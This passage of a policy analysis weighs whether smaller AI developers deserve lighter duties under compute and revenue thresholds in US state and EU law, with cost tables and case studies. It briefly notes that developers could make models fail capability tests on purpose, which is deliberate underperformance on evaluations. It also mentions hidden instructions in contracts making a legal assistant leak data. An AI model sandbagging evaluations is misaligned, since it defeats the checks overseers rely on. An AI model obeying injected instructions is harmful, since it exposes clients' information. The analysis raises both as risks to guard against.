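| Anthropic | Most 2026 models under 10^26; exact figures unknown | Over $500 million | Heavier tier if any model crossed 10^26 | Yes |
| Meta | About 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B; unknown for its newest models | Over $500 million | Heavier tier if any model crossed 10^26 | Yes |
| Z.ai | Unknown, but GLM-5.2 is very likely under 10^26 | About $105 million | Probably none | Unclear |
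| Reflection AI | Unknown for Beam | Unknown | None unless a model crossed 10^26 | Unclear |
| K2 Team | About 2 × 10^24 for pretraining its largest model | Unknown | None | No, unless the Commission designates the model |

Z.ai is the hardest developer to classify under EU law. If GLM-5.2 was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens, it would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP with about 56 billion active parameters. That number is plausible for a model with 700 billion total parameters, and reinforcement learning would add to the compute.

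Z.ai's sales could exceed $500 million in 2026, but the American state laws wouldn't apply to it unless it trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. If both happened, it would go straight from no duties under those laws to the heavier tier.

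## When does the argument for lighter duties hold, and when does it fail?

Lawmakers set these thresholds partly because they accepted an argument that smaller developers should have lighter duties. The argument usually rests on four claims:

1. Smaller developers make less dangerous models.
2. Compliance has fixed costs, which fall harder on smaller companies.
3. A weaker model adds little risk when stronger ones already exist.
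4. Heavy rules would entrench the largest companies.

The claims about danger concern how much harm a duty would prevent, while those about compliance and competition concern what it would cost. Roughly speaking, a duty is worth imposing if

p × r × H > C

where p is the yearly chance that a model contributes to a disaster, r is the share of that risk the duty would remove, H is the damage the disaster would do, and C is the yearly cost of the duty. If a disaster would do $1 billion of damage and a $50,000 duty would remove a tenth of the risk, the duty is worthwhile when the chance of disaster is more than one in 2,000 a year.

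The formula doesn't include the developer's size. A small developer may need help paying for a safeguard, but that doesn't by itself justify going without it. An exemption makes sense only if the model is less dangerous, or if the duty would do damage well beyond its direct cost, for instance by putting a useful company out of business.

### Do smaller developers make less dangerous models?

An analysis in Lawfare argues that California's $500 million revenue threshold puts responsibility on the companies with the most powerful and potentially riskiest systems. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, makes a similar argument about compute. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he objects to a 10^25 FLOP threshold because the leading models use about 10^27. With the lower threshold, rules meant for those models would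 also cover developers of much less capable ones.

The argument for lighter duties holds for most small developers. A university group or a start-up with $5 million can't train a model close to the frontier from scratch, and most don't want to.

The argument for lighter duties is much less reliable for companies in the middle, because compute is a poor guide to what their models can do. backslashN cites a clarification that Kaplan's figure of under 10^26 FLOP for most of Anthropic's 2026 models includes reinforcement learning, so those models would probably stay below California's threshold, which counts every stage of training. Sacks's figure is at least ten times too high for most of this year's Claude models, though it may fit the largest models from some labs.

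IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish reached the same conclusion, saying that regulators would miss some strong models if they relied only on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. He said this threshold had already left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. The threshold may not have been the only reason, since California's definition of a critical incident mostly requires that somebody gets hurt.

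Anthropic thought Claude 3.7 Sonnet was capable enough to justify uplift trials in biology. Yet according to a writer quoted by Willison (2025), the company said that the model's training fell short of 10^26 FLOP and that its price was in the tens of millions of dollars. More compute doesn't guarantee a better model, even within one company. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 did better on a range of tests.

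### How quickly compute thresholds go out of date

A fixed threshold also becomes less useful over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability, then assumed that a model's ability, A, depends on its training compute, F:

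A = k × ln F + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the training methods. The value of k averaged 0.168 within three families of Meta's Llama models, which were used because the members of each family shared methods and data. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

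The estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues got anything from no yearly improvement to a fiftyfold one, depending on which Llama family they used. The highest figures came from Llama 3.1, which they trust least. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two to six times a year, while Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from three to 60 times. The forum post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for the top of that range, although its data leave out proprietary models for which nobody has good compute figures.

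The table shows what some of these rates would mean at the chip prices used earlier. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $208 million at those prices.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until a 10^26 FLOP ability needs only 10^25 | Time until it costs $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 5.4 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 3.4 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 11 months |

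Cheaper chips would shorten the times in the last column. Smaller developers could therefore stay well behind the frontier and still eventually build models as dangerous as those that worry regulators today. Barnett points out that if a dangerous model becomes trainable below a threshold, governments have to lower the threshold. If such a model ever becomes trainable on a single consumer chip, limits on compute will stop working.

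Small developers may gain less from progress in efficiency than the averages suggest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites research that accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more at larger scales contributed a factor of 2,700, which leaves only about 2.6 for changes that help at any scale. If this pattern continues, someone training a tiny model will benefit much less than a lab training a huge one. This is less reassuring about near-frontier developers, whose training runs are already large.

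Lowering the threshold brings in more companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes Sacks's warning that Anthropic's draft bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He is right that more companies will cross 10^25 FLOP as chips get cheaper, but their models will also be more capable. If training becomes six times more efficient each year, a 10^25 FLOP run two years from now would produce a model that would take 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train today. Anthropic's June proposal also exempts companies below both its revenue and research spending thresholds, so an ordinary start-up wouldn't be covered just because it crossed the compute threshold.

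### Distillation and other short cuts

Distillation lets a developer train a smaller model on a strong model's solutions to hard problems, without repeating the enormous amount of trial and error the strong model needed to find them. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes distillation as separating a model's abilities from the original training run. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because such models distort the relationship between compute and ability.

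In early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues showed how cheap it can be to train a model on another model's outputs. They trained an open-weight model from Alibaba on 1,000 worked solutions collected from one of Google's models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, which would cost about $21 at $3 per chip-hour. The resulting model, s1-32B, beat OpenAI's o1-preview on two sets of mathematics problems, but not on difficult science questions.

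Much of the ability must already have been in Alibaba's model, since nobody can teach a model advanced mathematics from scratch with 1,000 examples. But the researchers could download that model for free. Even New York's abandoned clause on distilled models wouldn't have covered s1-32B, because it applied only to models that cost more than $5 million.

*Beyond Training* (2026), drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, lists other ways to reach frontier abilities while staying below a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge an existing model, or let a model do more computation each time it answers. With enough extra computation during answering, an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might take only 10^24. None of the legal thresholds that *Beyond Training* reviews counts the compute used for answering. Fine-tuning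 typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

Extra computation when a model answers is less of a loophole for people with little money, because they have to pay for it every time they use the model. Barnett notes that dangerous amounts of it may be feasible only on large computer clusters, which are easier to monitor. Distillation doesn't have this limit, because the smaller model stays cheap to run.

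### What would compliance cost?

The best-known argument about costs comes from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups including Mistral. In *AI Model Facts*, Perault argues on the firm's behalf that disclosure rules are expensive because companies face penalties for mistakes. A big company may have thousands of lawyers, while a start-up may have none. If each American state has different rules, a small team has to learn them all.

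These costs are hard to estimate. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) compares estimates for several rules. The rule closest to the frontier AI laws was a Biden administration proposal that would have required developers of advanced models and owners of very large computer clusters to report to the government every three months. Officials estimated that this would take 5,000 hours of work a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. Trade groups said this was far too low. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to estimate the hours as if they were compliance officers, and the highest estimate, from Claude, was 1,140 hours in the first year. The chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested a yearly cost of up to $815,500.

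The table applies these figures to the small and large developers in the earlier cost model. It prices each hour at $148, a market rate for consultants that Rinehart cites.

| Estimate | Cost | Share of a $5 million budget | Share of a $500 million budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | $49,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Claude | $169,000 | 3.4% | 0.03% |
| Payments executive | $815,500 | 16.3% | 0.16% |

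A small developer could afford the official figure but would struggle to pay the highest one. It would probably never have had to pay either amount, because the rule was aimed at companies with far more computing power than $5 million can buy. Fixed costs are a good reason not to extend such a rule to every small developer, but they are a much weaker objection to a rule that already exempts small developers.

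None of these estimates deserves much confidence. Trade groups have a reason to give high figures, and officials may have a reason to give low ones. In 2018, the US Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 official estimates of paperwork and found that one was too low by as much as $270 million, while another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Rinehart's chatbot experiment doesn't solve the problem, because the chatbots had no data on what companies spent. He concludes that they consistently predicted much higher costs than officials did, but ChatGPT's first-year estimates for two of the three rules were lower than the official ones.

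The number of hours also leaves out legal risk. *More on SB 53* warns that companies worried about lawsuits will tick boxes to protect themselves instead of improving safety. California has reduced this risk for smaller frontier developers by not fining them.

Perault would accept a short fact sheet from the developer of each base model. It could list the release date, training data cutoff, supported languages, company headquarters, a link to the terms of service and scores on standard tests. California's basic report for frontier developers is fairly similar, so the two sides are closer on the lightest duties than you would expect from their arguments.

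The sheet would include little about danger. Perault argues that forcing companies to speculate about future risks would violate the First Amendment, and he cites two cases in which a federal appeals court ruled against California's disclosure rules. If he is right, large companies would have the same defence, so this isn't an argument for treating small ones differently.

Perault would also exempt companies that only fine-tune models, because they can't know how someone else trained the original. That is reasonable for facts about the base model. But only the fine-tuner can say whether its own training weakened the model's refusals, and a few hundred dollars of testing would usually show whether it did. Perault allows for disclosures of facts that fine-tuners know, such as their own models' test scores, so a safety test run before and after fine-tuning could fit his proposal.

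Basic reporting also produces evidence about risks, a benefit that cost estimates omit. Ziosi describes a dilemma in which governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave people unprotected if they wait. California's law is meant to reduce this problem by producing such evidence. Developers with no reporting duties contribute none of it, which makes it harder to find out whether they really are less dangerous.

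### Does a weaker model add any risk?

Supporters of open-weight models often argue that people should judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what people could already do. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made this case in 2024. If a criminal can get the same help from a search engine or another model, blocking one more model prevents little harm and deprives everyone else of its benefits.

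The argument for lighter duties holds when equally capable models are already free to download, because releasing another adds little risk. It fails when the stronger model has safeguards and the weaker one does not.

Suppose a closed model could complete 90% of dangerous tasks, but its safeguards block 95% of attempts to misuse it. An attacker who tries a task has a 4.5% chance of success. If another developer publishes a weaker model that could complete 60% of the tasks, and the attacker removes its refusals, the chance of success rises to 60%, more than 13 times as high. These numbers are invented, but the difference in protection is real. For example, Anthropic released its Mythos model only under strong restrictions, while anyone can download Kimi K3, which sometimes completes a simulated network attack.

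A new model should be compared with the most capable model an attacker can actually use. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have both adopted limits that refer to other companies' models, including closed ones. A closed model that refuses to help attackers, or that only vetted customers can use, is a poor reason to publish a slightly weaker one.

Delay can still make a weaker model less dangerous. If a closed model finds thousands of software flaws and companies fix them, an open-weight model that finds the same flaws six months later will do less damage. This depends on organisations installing the fixes, and many update slowly. Biology offers less opportunity to prepare, because protecting the world's population against a new virus is harder than updating software.

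Small increases in capability also add up, which is the weakness of DeepSeek's tiers. If ten developers in turn each publish a model 5% more capable than the best open-weight model at the time, the tenth model is 63% more capable than the best one available before the first release.

A mistaken judgement about marginal risk is much more serious for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because nobody can recall the weights. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, whereas running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

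Open-weight advocates have a strong case against banning open-weight models, but a duty to test a model before publishing its weights isn't a ban. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, describes an open letter that Nvidia organised in July, when the Trump administration was considering restrictions. Most of the industry supported the letter, and OpenAI and Google signed it days after its release. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign. A developer can support open models while accepting that a few of them need more care.

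### Would heavy rules entrench the largest companies?

Perault argues that if start-ups have to spend money and staff time on compliance, they will have less for their products, and the market will become more concentrated. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished but to stop asking for an exemption from competition law "so you can form a cartel". Sacks also opposes a government approval process.

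Evidence from privacy law supports the worry that regulation can favor large companies. Garrett Johnson and colleagues studied more than 27,000 websites around the time the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites' use of outside technology suppliers fell by 15% for European visitors. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, especially Google and Facebook, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

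However, that law applied to businesses of almost every size, while the American frontier AI laws mostly don't. *sb 53 faqs*, which explains an earlier draft of California's law, replies on behalf of the draft's supporters that it covered only very large and wealthy developers, whether or not they published their weights. A company with no duties under the law can't lose customers because of the cost of complying, and it may even gain an advantage over larger rivals that must comply.

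Entrenchment is a more serious concern for companies just above a threshold. If a start-up has to hire auditors and write a detailed framework as soon as it begins to compete with OpenAI, the cost comes at a bad time. Introducing the duties gradually and offering free government testing would help.

McCandlish disputes that Anthropic is trying to burden its rivals. He said a lower compute threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently and so has more models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. He acknowledged that he can't see other companies' training figures. His claim is more relevant to other frontier labs than to small developers.

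Anthropic's draft bill also drew complaints that it was too weak. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the bill wouldn't require evaluators to have a licence. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. If so, compliance would be cheap, which makes the entrenchment charge less plausible. Anthropic could still be acting out of self-interest, because a large company can also benefit from weak rules that replace stricter ones.

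Sacks would rather rely on product liability, under which people can sue for the damage a product causes. Constantin reports that the EU will extend strict product liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026, so victims won't have to prove that the company was careless.

Liability works well for ordinary harms, but it works worst for small developers and catastrophic risks. A company with $5 million can't pay for $1 billion of damage. Any damage beyond what would bankrupt it costs it nothing more, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it much less reason to be careful than it gives Google. Compulsory insurance could partly solve this, although insurers would need a way to estimate the risk.

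### Harms that need little capability

The argument for lighter duties is strongest for small developers whose models can't contribute to a catastrophe, but it doesn't hold for all other kinds of harm.

The argument for lighter duties fails most clearly for sexual images of children, which models trained with relatively little compute can produce. The developers of the first version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, reported about 150,000 chip-hours of training. If each chip performed 100 trillion operations a second, training took about 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly 2,000 times less than California's threshold. In 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found offenders using openly available image models to produce abuse material.

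Being behind the frontier offers no protection here, since a model from 2022 is already good enough to make abusive sexual images. Cost isn't much of an excuse either, because even a small nonprofit can compare its training images with known abuse material. The argument that similar models already exist is more persuasive, since one more image generator may make little difference to a determined offender who already has others. But an easy-to-use service can bring in people who would never have installed such software, as xAI's Grok did when it let users of X undress people in photographs.

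The same reasoning applies to companion chatbots for teenagers and to services that store private conversations. A ten-person company should have to file fewer reports than Google, but it has the same duty to keep its customers' messages out of an open database.

### What should trigger a duty?

Laws could base duties on training compute, revenue, measured capability, the number of users or the release of weights. Each has a different weakness.

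| Trigger | Main advantage | What it misses | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers can estimate it before training | Efficient, distilled and specialised models | Build on someone else's model, or use more compute for answering |
| Revenue | Auditors check it | Rich start-ups with few sales, and models given away free | Delay sales, or license the model to a separate company |
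| Measured capability | Closest to the danger | Abilities nobody tested for | Test half-heartedly, or train the model to fail known tests |
| Number of users | Suited to everyday harms | One dangerous user, and copies running on private computers | Count users narrowly, or reach them through other companies' products |
| Release of weights | Identifies decisions nobody can reverse | Hosted services and stolen models | Share the weights with many customers without formally publishing them |

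*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her criticism is fair if a threshold lets some developers ignore the risk entirely, but too harsh if it only decides who has to look more closely at a model.

Size thresholds can also change how companies behave. Luis Garicano and colleagues found in 2016 that unusually many French firms stopped growing at 49 employees, because a range of labour rules began at 50. An AI company is unlikely to turn away $100 million in sales to avoid writing a safety framework, but it might delay recording some revenue. The state laws count affiliates, which prevents the simplest way around a threshold, splitting one company into two.

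The EU's Digital Services Act already gives online platforms extra duties once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU. Zalando, a fashion retailer, went to court over how the European Commission had counted its users, and lost in 2025. Even a company with detailed sales records can dispute such a number, and the developer of a downloadable model has far less data for counting its users.

Measured capability is the best trigger in principle, but someone has to measure it, and the developer may not know which duties apply until training is finished. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pretraining loss as one measure for pacing development. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Labs would agree on common limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. As a trigger, loss would have an advantage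 over compute, because a developer with better methods couldn't avoid it just by training with less compute. But as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss could differ a lot in how dangerous they are.

Combining triggers would avoid some of these problems. The rules could require a quick capability test from any developer that uses a lot of compute, plans to publish its model's weights, or trains on a large amount of biological data. The heavier duties would depend on the result. A developer whose model scored low would pay only for the test, and one with an efficient but dangerous model couldn't avoid the heavier duties by citing its low compute or revenue. Someone independent would still need to check a sample of the tests, because a developer could easily get a low score on purpose.

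### A ten-person firm with a legal assistant

Suppose a firm fine-tunes GLM-5.2 on 100 million tokens of contracts and sells access to lawyers. If the model uses 40 billion parameters for each token, the training takes about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 17 chip-hours.

The case for light duties is very strong here. GLM-5.2 is a capable model, but the firm has added nothing to the model's knowledge of viruses or hacking, and anyone who wants those abilities can download the original. Complying with the federal reporting rule would take one of the ten employees about nine weeks, even by the official estimate of 333 hours, with almost no benefit to public safety.

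The firm still needs to protect its customers by checking whether fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals, keeping clients' documents separate, and testing whether hidden instructions in a contract can make the assistant leak information. Ordinary contract and negligence law can deal with much of the remaining risk. The EU's new liability rules may help less, because they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, such as the money a client loses in a lawsuit after bad advice.

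### A near-frontier developer with $105 million in revenue

Z.ai's 2025 revenue was just above the $100 million threshold that a California Assembly committee first proposed, but far below the one in the final law. If its compute was also high enough for the law to apply, raising the threshold would have moved such a company from the large group to the small one for reasons unrelated to how dangerous its models were.

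The argument for lighter duties mostly fails for this company, because its best model is only about six months behind the frontier and it can afford the testing. The highest compliance estimate, $815,500, would be 0.18% of the roughly $460 million the company spent on research and development, and a $1.9 million laboratory uplift trial would be 0.4%.

How much risk a release adds depends on what else people can already download. GLM-5.2 probably had no open-weight equal when it came out, so Z.ai couldn't argue that an equally good model was already public. Z.ai could argue this for a later model that only matched Kimi K3.

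The worry about entrenchment has some force, because strict licensing could remove open-weight models from companies like Z.ai, which are among the few serious alternatives to the leading American labs. This is a reason to choose duties carefully. Before publishing a model's weights, such a company should test what the model can do after someone removes its refusals, have outside biologists and security experts check the results, and explain its decision to publish.

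### A university lab with a biological model

A specialised model can be powerful without much compute. Biological models, for example, may be trained on DNA or proteins instead of ordinary text. Evo 2, which the nonprofit Arc Institute and several universities released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. That implies about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 1/45 of the American states' threshold. In September 2025, researchers used Evo models to design complete viruses that infect bacteria, and more than a dozen of the designs worked, though those viruses are harmless to people.

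Most current laws would not cover such a model. It is too small to meet the state thresholds, and New York also exempts academic research. The EU's rules for general-purpose models probably don't apply either, because the model doesn't produce text, speech, images or video. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

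The danger depends mainly on the model's data and task, and the lab's small size is almost no guide to it. A model trained to predict which mutations help a virus spread between people clearly needs special treatment, unlike one that predicts how crop proteins fold. The existence of stronger models doesn't always justify lighter duties, because a general chatbot may be much worse at this particular task. It is somewhat reassuring that specialized biology models are mainly useful to people who already know how to work in a laboratory, so they probably help novices less.

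Costs matter more for a lab of eight people than for Z.ai. Such a lab can't write a company-sized safety framework, and its work doesn't require one, but it can take a few targeted measures. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, which is fairly simple when databases label each genome by species. Because further training may restore some of the missing knowledge, the lab should also ask independent biosecurity experts to review a high-risk model before it publishes the weights. If the experts are worried, the lab can instead offer hosted access to researchers it has checked.
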